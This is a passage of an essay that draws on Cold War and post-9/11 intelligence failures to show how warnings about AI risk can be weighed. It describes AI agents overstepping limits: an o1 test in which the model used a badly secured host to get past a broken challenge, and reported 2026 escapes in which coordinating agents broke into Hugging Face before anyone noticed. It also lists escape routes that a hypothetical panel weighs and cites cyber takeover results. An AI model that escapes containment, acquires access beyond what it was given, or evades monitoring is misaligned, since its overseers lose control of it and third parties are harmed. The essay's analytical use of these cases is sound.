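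The first Soviet ICBM was a reliable rocket but a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts did not know about that decision, so when they saw the tests continue, they inferred that deployment would follow.

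They did have signs that something was wrong. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, while an American manufacturer had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. That November, a panel of outside experts expected another 20 to 30 tests by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. The U-2 photographed one launch pad at the main test site in August 1957, and the CIA's history of the aircraft (1992) records that there was still only one in July 1959, with two more under construction.

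Proctor and a colleague, Roland Inlow, also asked American contractors what deploying 500 missiles would involve, and concluded that it would take many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing evidence of Soviet missiles. Officers in its bomber command claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If a photograph with no missiles in it only shows how well they are hidden, no photograph can count against the claim. Some of the outside critics known as Team B reasoned similarly in 1976, when they took a lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system as a possible sign that the system had been secretly deployed.

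### How Corona settled the dispute

Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of all potential launch sites could have proved that the Soviet Union had not deployed ICBMs widely. That standard is stricter than the dispute required. Suppose that 200 launchers stood in 25 groups of eight, scattered at random across the likely areas. If photographs covered a share c of those areas, the chance of missing every group would be:

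(1 − c)^25

With 10 per cent coverage, the chance of missing every group is about 7 per cent. With 50 per cent coverage, it is about one in 33 million. But if there were only two groups, photographs of half the area would miss both a quarter of the time. Ruling out a large force therefore takes much less coverage than ruling out a small one. The real chance of detection would be lower, because a government hiding missiles would choose places that it expected aircraft to miss.

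In August 1960, the first fully successful mission of Corona, America's first spy satellite programme, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In June 1961 the agencies' main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had good coverage of just over half the areas where deployment was most likely, and they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. This was still too high, but their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the later count of 91. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250.

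The same evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The analysts concluded that they had underestimated how many of these Soviet planners wanted. A report calling "the Soviet missile threat" a false alarm would have been right about the threat to the United States but badly wrong about the threat to Europe.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

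In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, their last full assessment dated from December 2000. They finished the new estimate on 1 October, so analysts had time to do little more than rearrange what they already believed.

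UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so recent evidence was scarce. Analysts also remembered that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found Iraq's nuclear programme to be much more advanced than the agencies had known. In the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), analysts judged that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The lack of evidence could equally have meant that there was little to find, but they had assumed from the start that the programmes existed.

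Analysts had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, yet estimated it at 100 to 500 metric tons. They also thought they saw growing activity at suspected sites. A presidential commission later found, in *Case Study*, that the apparent increase was at least partly because satellites had begun photographing the sites more often. The claims about biological weapons relied heavily on a source codenamed Curveball.

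The main evidence for the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was its attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium for a bomb, and argued that the specifications were stricter than rockets required. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. But the department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted the programme.

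The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented more fully. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and it refused to predict when Iraq would complete "activities it does not now see happening." The tubes had the same 81-millimetre diameter as a rocket Iraq already made. UN inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, reached a similar conclusion before the invasion, and investigators found no centrifuge programme afterwards.

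The argument about the tubes repeated the mistake made with factory floor space. The tubes could be used in centrifuges, and most agencies treated that possibility as evidence that Iraq was already pursuing a nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau avoided this mistake by insisting on signs of an actual programme. It was right about the nuclear programme, but it did not dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

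The public received a more confident version. On 4 October the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper with almost identical key judgements, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate*, a comparison of the two texts, shows that the public paper omitted "We judge that", which made the judgement look like a statement of fact.

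### What an interest says about a claim

Air Force officers had an obvious interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force, since these would justify a large American one. Army and Navy officers, who competed with the Air Force for money, had the opposite interest. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

The Army and Navy's low forecast in the previous estimate was the closest to the truth, but according to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force had taken it seriously, partly because the two services' motive was so plain. The Navy also had a poor record, since its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

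Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made an American ICBM and would sell more if the Soviet threat was large. In August 1958 he told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviet Union had tested many more than six missiles. Dulles had the claim investigated, and the investigators found nothing to support it. But Lanphier had also noticed, correctly, that a country that had tested only six missiles could not deploy hundreds on the predicted schedule. He concluded that the test count was wrong, when in fact the schedule was.

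A claim that suits the speaker is weak evidence because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. Suppose an organisation would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where a threat is real and in 80 per cent of cases where it is not. If you thought the threat 50 per cent likely beforehand, the alarm should raise your estimate only to about 53 per cent (0.9/1.7). The speaker's interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but not a reason to think the threat less likely.

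### Who gains from alarm about AI, and who from reassurance

AI developers can gain from both overstating and understating the threat. A warning advertises a model, and it may also lead to strict rules that keep smaller competitors out. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of such models, arguing that the rules should be federal. The two positions are compatible, but a company would also have taken both if it expected to benefit from distant rules and suffer from imminent ones.

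A company can also benefit from a rival's progress. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese companies could train on any data while American ones could not use copyrighted works. That may be true, but it also supported OpenAI's side in a legal dispute that could cost it a great deal of money. Intelligence agencies and defence ministries may win larger budgets by warning about China, as the Air Force did by warning about the Soviet Union.

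AI safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Most of their staff probably agree, and many could earn more elsewhere, but an organisation set up to study a risk will rarely announce that the risk has gone away.

On the other side, chip makers, investors and companies that want to release models quickly all gain if governments think the risks are small. So do ministers who have promised growth from AI. Academics who made their names by criticising exaggerated claims would find it awkward to change their minds. Since nearly everyone who knows much about AI has an interest in the answer, an assessor who excluded interested parties would have few experts left to ask.

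### "AI as normal technology" and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They treat inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. A company can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and factories then have to reorganise their work, train people and satisfy regulators. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity.

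They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A very capable model has little power if people give it little freedom and no connection to anything important. They therefore favor helping society withstand accidents and attacks over restricting who may build advanced models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies.

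Scott Alexander and other members of the *AI 2027* team replied that July in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. Their scenario also places the decisive change inside AI companies, where models speed up the work of building better models, so it would not have to wait for hospitals to reorganise.

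In a later joint essay, the two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system with strong general abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They disagreed about whether that was likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction would have helped in 1956, when analysts treated the capacity of Soviet factories as a forecast of how many bombers the air force would have. Someone who treats a model's test score as a forecast of damage makes the same mistake. But the average speed of adoption matters less for deliberate harm. Even if 99 per cent of organisations take a decade to use AI well, a criminal group in the remaining 1 per cent can still attack the others next month. Its success depends on how much work remains after the model has given its advice, and more remains in a biological attack than in an attack on a computer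 network.

### Biology: warnings and a randomised trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help. Both companies were acting on a risk they could not rule out. Anyone who reported that the companies had found their models could help build such weapons left out this uncertainty, as the 2002 white paper did.

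Anthropic also had some positive evidence. In a small trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. But a good written plan is only evidence of what someone might be able to do.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone on laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the process for producing a virus. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

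Only four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). The models therefore did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

The trial had too few successes, however, to measure smaller effects reliably. By a standard approximation, AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by almost 80 per cent to nearly tripling it. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but this too could have been chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

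These results are good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had removed the need for laboratory skill, but they do not show that the companies were wrong to take precautions. They provide little evidence about trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can carry out the advice, and none about models released since. A government that cites the trial to dismiss a warning about a 2026 model would be relying on evidence that may be out of date.

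### Cyber: warnings and a simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Such a claim also works as an advertisement, so there was good reason to check it.

UK AISI had built a suitable test, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. In March, it reported that the average number of steps completed with the same amount of computation had risen from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. No model tested by then had finished the attack. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts, and 22 steps on average.

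The test largely confirmed the warning. UK AISI, which had no product to sell, designed it, and the model had to carry out a whole attack rather than just answer questions about one. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But they show that the model could do it, and even a rate of about 7 per cent is worrying if an attacker can keep trying.

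The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The results confirmed a capability, but the number of successful real attacks also depends on defenders, attackers' motives and access to the model. Three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that at least some AI systems could do serious damage outside a simulation.

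The threat from AI to networks was real, but novices could do less in a laboratory in 2025 than some warnings suggested. An assessor would therefore have been wrong to dismiss all warnings about AI or to believe them all.

### Checks that would have exposed the gaps

Analysts in the 1950s could have made several of the decisive checks before Corona flew. In some cases they did, but they could not persuade others. Each of these checks has a rough equivalent for AI.

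| Check | Result in the 1950s | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Count finished products | Tail numbers suggested half the assumed rate of Bison production | Measure what people or agents complete, as in the biology trial |
| Ask what else must be happening if the threat is real | Nobody saw the workforce needed for 500 missiles | Look for attacks in the records of victims and security companies |
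| Compare progress with the steps required | Six tests where at least 20 were needed | Test whether a model can finish every stage of an attack |
| Ask people with the opposite interest | The Army and Navy gave lower figures | Give the same test records to the claim's critics |
| Examine the previous forecast | Eisenhower learned why the bomber gap had been wrong | Grade earlier warnings and reassurances |

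When critics accused President Eisenhower of allowing a missile gap in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old bomber estimates depended on a second factory that nobody had built. Eisenhower then felt able to resist the alarm about missiles.

The record of AI warnings is harder to interpret. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was more early than baseless, because later models did make such text cheap to produce.

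Checking a range of assumptions helps only if the range is wide enough. Strategists at RAND, a research organisation funded largely by the Air Force, had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. To be cautious, they also calculated what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked with 150 or 250. RAND got its figures from the Air Force, so the strategists did not know that some agencies expected only 50. An AI assessor who tests a conclusion only against a developer's high and low scenarios may also miss outside estimates that fall beyond that range.

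Even conclusive evidence may not end a public dispute if it stays secret. When the CIA lowered its estimate of Soviet bombers in November 1956, it could not mention the U-2. According to the CIA, some members of Congress suspected a political motive behind either the old figures or the new ones. Senators who later accused Eisenhower of neglecting the missile gap did not know about the U-2 either. Governments that keep their tests of AI models secret may face the same suspicion, even when their results are right.

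## Imagining failures that have never happened

The Air Force analysts overestimated a danger they knew about, the Soviet missile force, but assessors can also miss a danger entirely. In such a failure of imagination, nobody considers a possibility that the evidence could have suggested, so nobody looks for it or prepares for it. People who assess AI have good reason to fear this, because some of the worst outcomes they have to judge have never happened.

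The phrase "failure of imagination" became common after 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. But several people in the US government had already thought of a similar attack.

### Who had thought of aircraft as weapons

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, lists earlier signs that terrorists might use planes as weapons. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 US agencies received a report, which they could not corroborate, of Libyans who wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.

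In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

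In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as something al-Qaeda might attempt. They thought it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners at NORAD, which defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon. They dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

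None of this led to a serious analysis. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. The FAA's judgement depended on what al-Qaeda wanted from a hijacking. The CIA could have examined that question, but it wrote no assessment of possible hijackings. Its Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who mostly worked on intelligence collection. The centre set up a branch for longer-range analysis in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

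Officials did fail to imagine how many people an attack might kill. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and asked her to picture the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans. Almost 3,000 people died. Before then, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The Commission thought officials were still unsure whether they faced a worse version of ordinary terrorism or something new.

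### The four neglected steps

The Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination." It thought a method already existed. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had spent decades working out how to avoid another surprise attack, and most versions of their approach had four steps:

1. Think about how an adversary might launch a surprise attack.
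2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to get an earlier warning.

The Counterterrorist Center did not analyze how terrorists might use aircraft in an attack. If it had looked at the problem from al-Qaeda's side, the 9/11 Commission argued, it would soon have noticed the main obstacle: finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious indicator, and the agencies could have asked for reports of it.

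In July 2001, two months before the September 11 attacks, an FBI agent described possible terrorists taking aviation courses in Arizona. In August, officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." These reports had no effect on warnings of an attack, because nobody had decided beforehand what such news would mean.

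The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." It made an exception for analysis of al-Qaeda's potential use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts had therefore used the methods to imagine attacks, but with weapons that the hijackers did not use.

The Commission's reconstruction is convincing about flight training, but it starts from the attack and works backwards. Analysts who took the four steps in 2000 would also have had to consider trucks, boats, trains and chemical plants, and a small staff would have had to follow separate indicators for each. The Commission acknowledged the problem of hindsight at the start of its chapter. Its argument supports the modest claim that an agency that takes the four steps for its most dangerous adversary has a better chance of understanding a report like the one on Moussaoui.

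### Making somebody responsible for disagreeing

After US agencies failed to foresee the October 1973 war, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal system for challenging analysts' conclusions. According to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article published by the CIA, the proposal never led to a unit or a required procedure, though its lessons influenced what came after 2001.

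George Tenet, then the CIA's director, created the Red Cell the day after the September 11 attacks. The small group, made up mainly of CIA analysts, was assigned to question assumptions and think up unlikely scenarios. Clement notes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that it began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. In a memo that WikiLeaks published in 2010, for example, the Red Cell asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

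The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons. That mistake is weak evidence about the group's value, since the group had started out working on terrorism, but having such a group clearly does not protect every estimate.

Congress then wrote this idea into the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which told the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, of their products. The Act also requires regular reviews of finished analysis by people who did not help produce it. Reviewers should check, among other things, whether analysts separated evidence from assumptions and included alternative analyses where appropriate.

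The words "as appropriate" let the agencies decide when a challenge is needed. The duty applies to the information and conclusions in intelligence products, which suits a case like Iraq, where analysts had written an estimate that needed challenging. It would have helped less before 11 September, because the CIA had written nothing about hijacking scenarios and a red team would have had no conclusion to challenge.

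### Do structured techniques work?

Agencies also trained their analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose weak reasoning or prompt new ideas. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and look for evidence against them. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it.

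*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether these techniques helped. The few experiments gave mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College reported two controlled experiments with military analysts. A structured way of testing hypotheses made them markedly more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only in people without a professional intelligence background. Academic studies of devil's advocates found that they sometimes made a group more confident in its original view.

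The psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published another discouraging result in 2018. They compared intelligence analysts newly trained in ACH with untrained colleagues on a task that had a correct answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

RAND's team also read 63 papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only 18 visibly used a structured technique. Those papers generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that present conditions or trends would continue. This is the best evidence that the techniques help with imagination, but it is weak because analysts may have chosen them for questions that already had several plausible answers, and the reviewers did not check which papers turned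 out to be right.

The experiments mostly measured how well people judged hypotheses, which is a different skill from thinking of one that nobody has mentioned. An agency could therefore reasonably use brainstorming or a red team to find neglected dangers, but it has little basis to claim that these methods will make its probability estimates more accurate.

### What happens to a probability when people imagine the details

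Imagining a danger in detail can make it seem more likely. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who considered "natural causes" as a whole put the probability at 58 per cent on average. Others judged the same deaths in three separate categories and gave 22 per cent for heart disease, 18 per cent for cancer and 33 per cent for other natural causes, which adds up to 73 per cent.

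Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory. People judge a description by how much support, or evidence, it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When somebody divides A into parts A1 and A2, the parts usually bring to mind more than the whole did:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Dividing a danger into scenarios, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to make people judge it more probable, even if they have learned nothing new about the world.

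Suppose a panel estimates the risk that an AI agent will escape from a developer's test environment next year and do serious damage. It first puts the overall risk at 8 per cent. It then considers four routes: a mistake in setting up the test, an unknown software flaw, stolen passwords and a deceived employee. Each sounds plausible, and the panel gives each one 5 per cent. The four add up to 20 per cent, two and a half times the first estimate.

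The panel's two answers could be consistent if the routes overlap, because one escape might involve both a software flaw and a stolen password. But if each of the four routes has a 5 per cent chance and the overall chance of escape is 8 per cent, the average escape would have to involve two and a half routes. If the routes were independent, the chance of an escape by at least one would be about 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95^4).

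If the panel counts each escape only under the route that mattered most, the routes cannot overlap. Assuming the list is complete, the four routes and "no escape" should then add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 112, because the panel's first answer implied a 92 per cent chance of no escape. There is more than one way to remove the excess:

| Treatment of the answers | Risk of escape | No escape |
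|---|---|---|
| Judged as a whole | 8% | 92% |
| Four routes judged separately | 20% | 92% |
| All five answers divided by 1.12 | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| 2.4 points subtracted from all five answers | 10.4% | 89.6% |

Both corrections make the numbers consistent, but one gives a much larger risk than the other. Mandel and his colleagues found that making analysts' answers consistent and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent, so correction can be worthwhile. But the experimenters knew the right answer in that task, and nobody knows it for an AI disaster that has no precedent.

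The higher figure may be the better one. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left major causes off the list, people gave the category "all other problems" far too little extra weight, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Similarly, the panel may have said 8 per cent because it had forgotten about stolen passwords.

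But scenarios can also make good forecasters worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Tetlock asked specialists about the futures of Canada and Japan. After imagining various outcomes in detail, they gave substantial probabilities to so many that the total exceeded 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the others.

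Two defenders of the structured techniques, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, reply that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures and do not treat them as predictions. This is a reasonable use, but a minister who has just read a gripping account of an AI disaster will probably think such a disaster more likely, even if the report says it is not a prediction. The month-by-month detail in *AI 2027* likewise makes its story easier to believe, although each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

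Assessors can reduce the effect by describing the ways a danger might fail to occur in as much detail as the danger itself. They can also check whether the difference between the estimates would change the decision. If an escape would cost 100 million dollars and a precaution that prevents it costs 5 million, the precaution is worth buying whether the probability of escape is 8 or 20 per cent. If the precaution costs 15 million, it is worth buying only at 20 per cent, so the decision depends on which question the panel chose to ask, and ministers should know that before they spend the money.

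### Exercises about AI

Clarke's 1998 exercise was imaginative and exposed a real gap in the rules for shooting down an aircraft, but no one closed the gap afterwards. This suggests that an exercise about AI is more useful if it leads somebody to change a plan, buy a defence or start collecting evidence.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies that are racing to build very powerful AI. Players choose which research to pursue and take actions such as spying, negotiating or threatening force, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The others involved groups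 such as university courses, think tanks, student societies, insurers and AI companies. At least 39 games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

Theft was one of the most common events. Players stole models or secret methods, often surprising a team that had neglected security. Races tended to end badly because the losing side used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Governments usually reacted late. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

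These results are better treated as ideas to investigate than as evidence of what will happen. The same three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up the lessons. A facilitator who expects races to be dangerous will tend to run games in which races turn out to be dangerous. The facilitators also had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

The game did help with continuity bias. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, and were later dismayed to find that the faster rate was surprisingly accurate. They still missed important developments. They gave the main roles to large companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, but start-ups such as OpenAI led much of the progress.

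Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game mainly to teach, and the effects they describe are on players' beliefs. The facilitators had the impression that players became more willing to discuss extreme changes and more aware of security. A separate study was to test these impressions with surveys and interviews. If an AI company improved its security after a game, that would be much stronger evidence that the game had worked.

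Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for the world in 2030 for the country's AI safety summit in November 2023, after consulting experts from government, industry and universities. In one, people release powerful but unpredictable open models, which cause harm through misuse and accidents. In another, AI disappoints its investors and users. It was sensible to include disappointment, since a set of only disasters would have encouraged the inflated probability estimates that Tversky and Koehler found.

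The Office for Science offered the scenarios as material for testing policies, so their value depends on whether departments used them that way. The scenarios cannot have prompted the government to start testing models, because it had set up UK AISI's predecessor months before the summit.

One American exercise did contribute to a plan. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to rehearse the response to a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide for companies and agencies on sharing information about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, and the guide deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, not with systems that escape their developers' control.

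In March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on emerging risks, asked the US Senate to consider that second danger. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes an advanced system that could "break out of the box" and act across the internet. Mitre wanted the government to have plans ready in case people lost control of such a system.

### Had anyone imagined the escapes of 2026?

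In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, compared the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from their test environments to the warnings before 11 September. She wrote, "Our failure of imagination has to end here."

But people had been imagining such escapes for years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a paper on how to confine an AI system and why confinement might fail. In April 2025 UK AISI released RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether a model has the skills to copy itself to other computers without permission.

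OpenAI had even seen a small version of what happened at Hugging Face. Its September 2024 system card for the model o1 describes a cybersecurity test in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag, but a fault stopped the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly secured control system on the computer hosting the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this particular behaviour harmless, but pointed out that the model, faced with an impossible goal, had acquired more access and used it in an unexpected way.

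Less than two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been working on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. People have predicted so many things that it is easy to find an old prediction that matches a new event. The o1 case is much better evidence than such a match, because the developer itself had recorded a similar reaction to a similar test.

OpenAI did less well at the later steps. According to Easterly's article, the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. Any monitoring it had did not alert the right people in time, and its barriers did not contain the agents. OpenAI had imagined this kind of failure but did not build adequate detection and defences against it, much as Clarke's exercise had not changed the rules for fighter pilots.

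A lack of imagination was still part of the problem. Both Mitre's testimony and the o1 system card concerned a single system, whereas the Hugging Face agents worked together through their message board. NORAD had made a similar mistake when it imagined hijacked aircraft but assumed they would come from overseas, giving pilots time to intercept them. A developer that expects one agent to escape may watch each agent separately and miss what they are doing together.

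Easterly proposed a weekly council of AI companies and senior security officials that would review incidents and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind them might be. A group that asks this every week will probably come to think disaster more likely, even in weeks when it learns nothing. Her plan partly guards against this by requiring the council to set out the evidence for and against each scenario. The council would also send its assessment to one White House official with the authority to order more tests or start an emergency response. In 1998, Clarke had no such official who could take over the problem of the missing rules.

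## Warning indicators for an AI catastrophe

The four steps that US agencies neglected before 11 September belong to an older method called indicators and warning. Analysts list in advance the observable signs that a feared event is approaching, then watch for them. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning problems for the US government for three decades, wrote a classified textbook on the method in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains it in a shorter, unclassified form.

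### How Grabo taught the method

Her examples came mostly from the Second World War and the Cold War, when the feared event was usually an invasion. In outline, an analyst who followed her advice would:

1. Choose the event to watch for.
2. List the steps it requires. Any army must supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order to attack. The country's military doctrine and its conduct in recent crises supply more detail.
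3. Work out what outsiders could observe of each step.
4. Establish what is normal, so that a departure stands out.
5. Collect reports and arrange them by the date when each thing happened, not the date when the report arrived.
6. Judge the pattern as a whole.
7. Tell a decision-maker, who must understand that this is a warning.

Grabo cautioned against using a list of indicators as a scorecard and wrote that the "mere ticking off of items" had never produced a warning. Even a huge mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the steps on a good list, and intelligence collectors see only a fraction of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union prepared thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba, and no rumour of this reached the West from inside the country.

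Indicators are just as unreliable a guide to timing. Agencies once sorted them into long-, medium- and short-range ones, but most gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready at the border since May, whereas the Soviet army took only days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956.

A baseline is hard to establish. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time. An analyst who reported every day that nothing unusual was happening would therefore be right on about 95 per cent of days without looking at any evidence. A long run of correct reassurances is weak evidence that the analyst would notice preparations for an attack.

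Grabo thought the chronology in step 5 was the most useful tool, because it can show that events that seemed unrelated when they were reported began in the same week. Critics objected that a chronology makes coincidences look like a plot. She conceded that this could happen if analysts included everything, but replied that after a crisis, people nearly always judge more of the information relevant than they did at the time. That may be true of crises, but she had no matching count of the quiet periods in which odd reports piled up and led nowhere.

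### Israel in May and October 1973

Grabo listed Egypt's attack on Israel on 6 October 1973 among the cases in which analysts had indications but too many people would not believe them. Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory, later known as the Conception, that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

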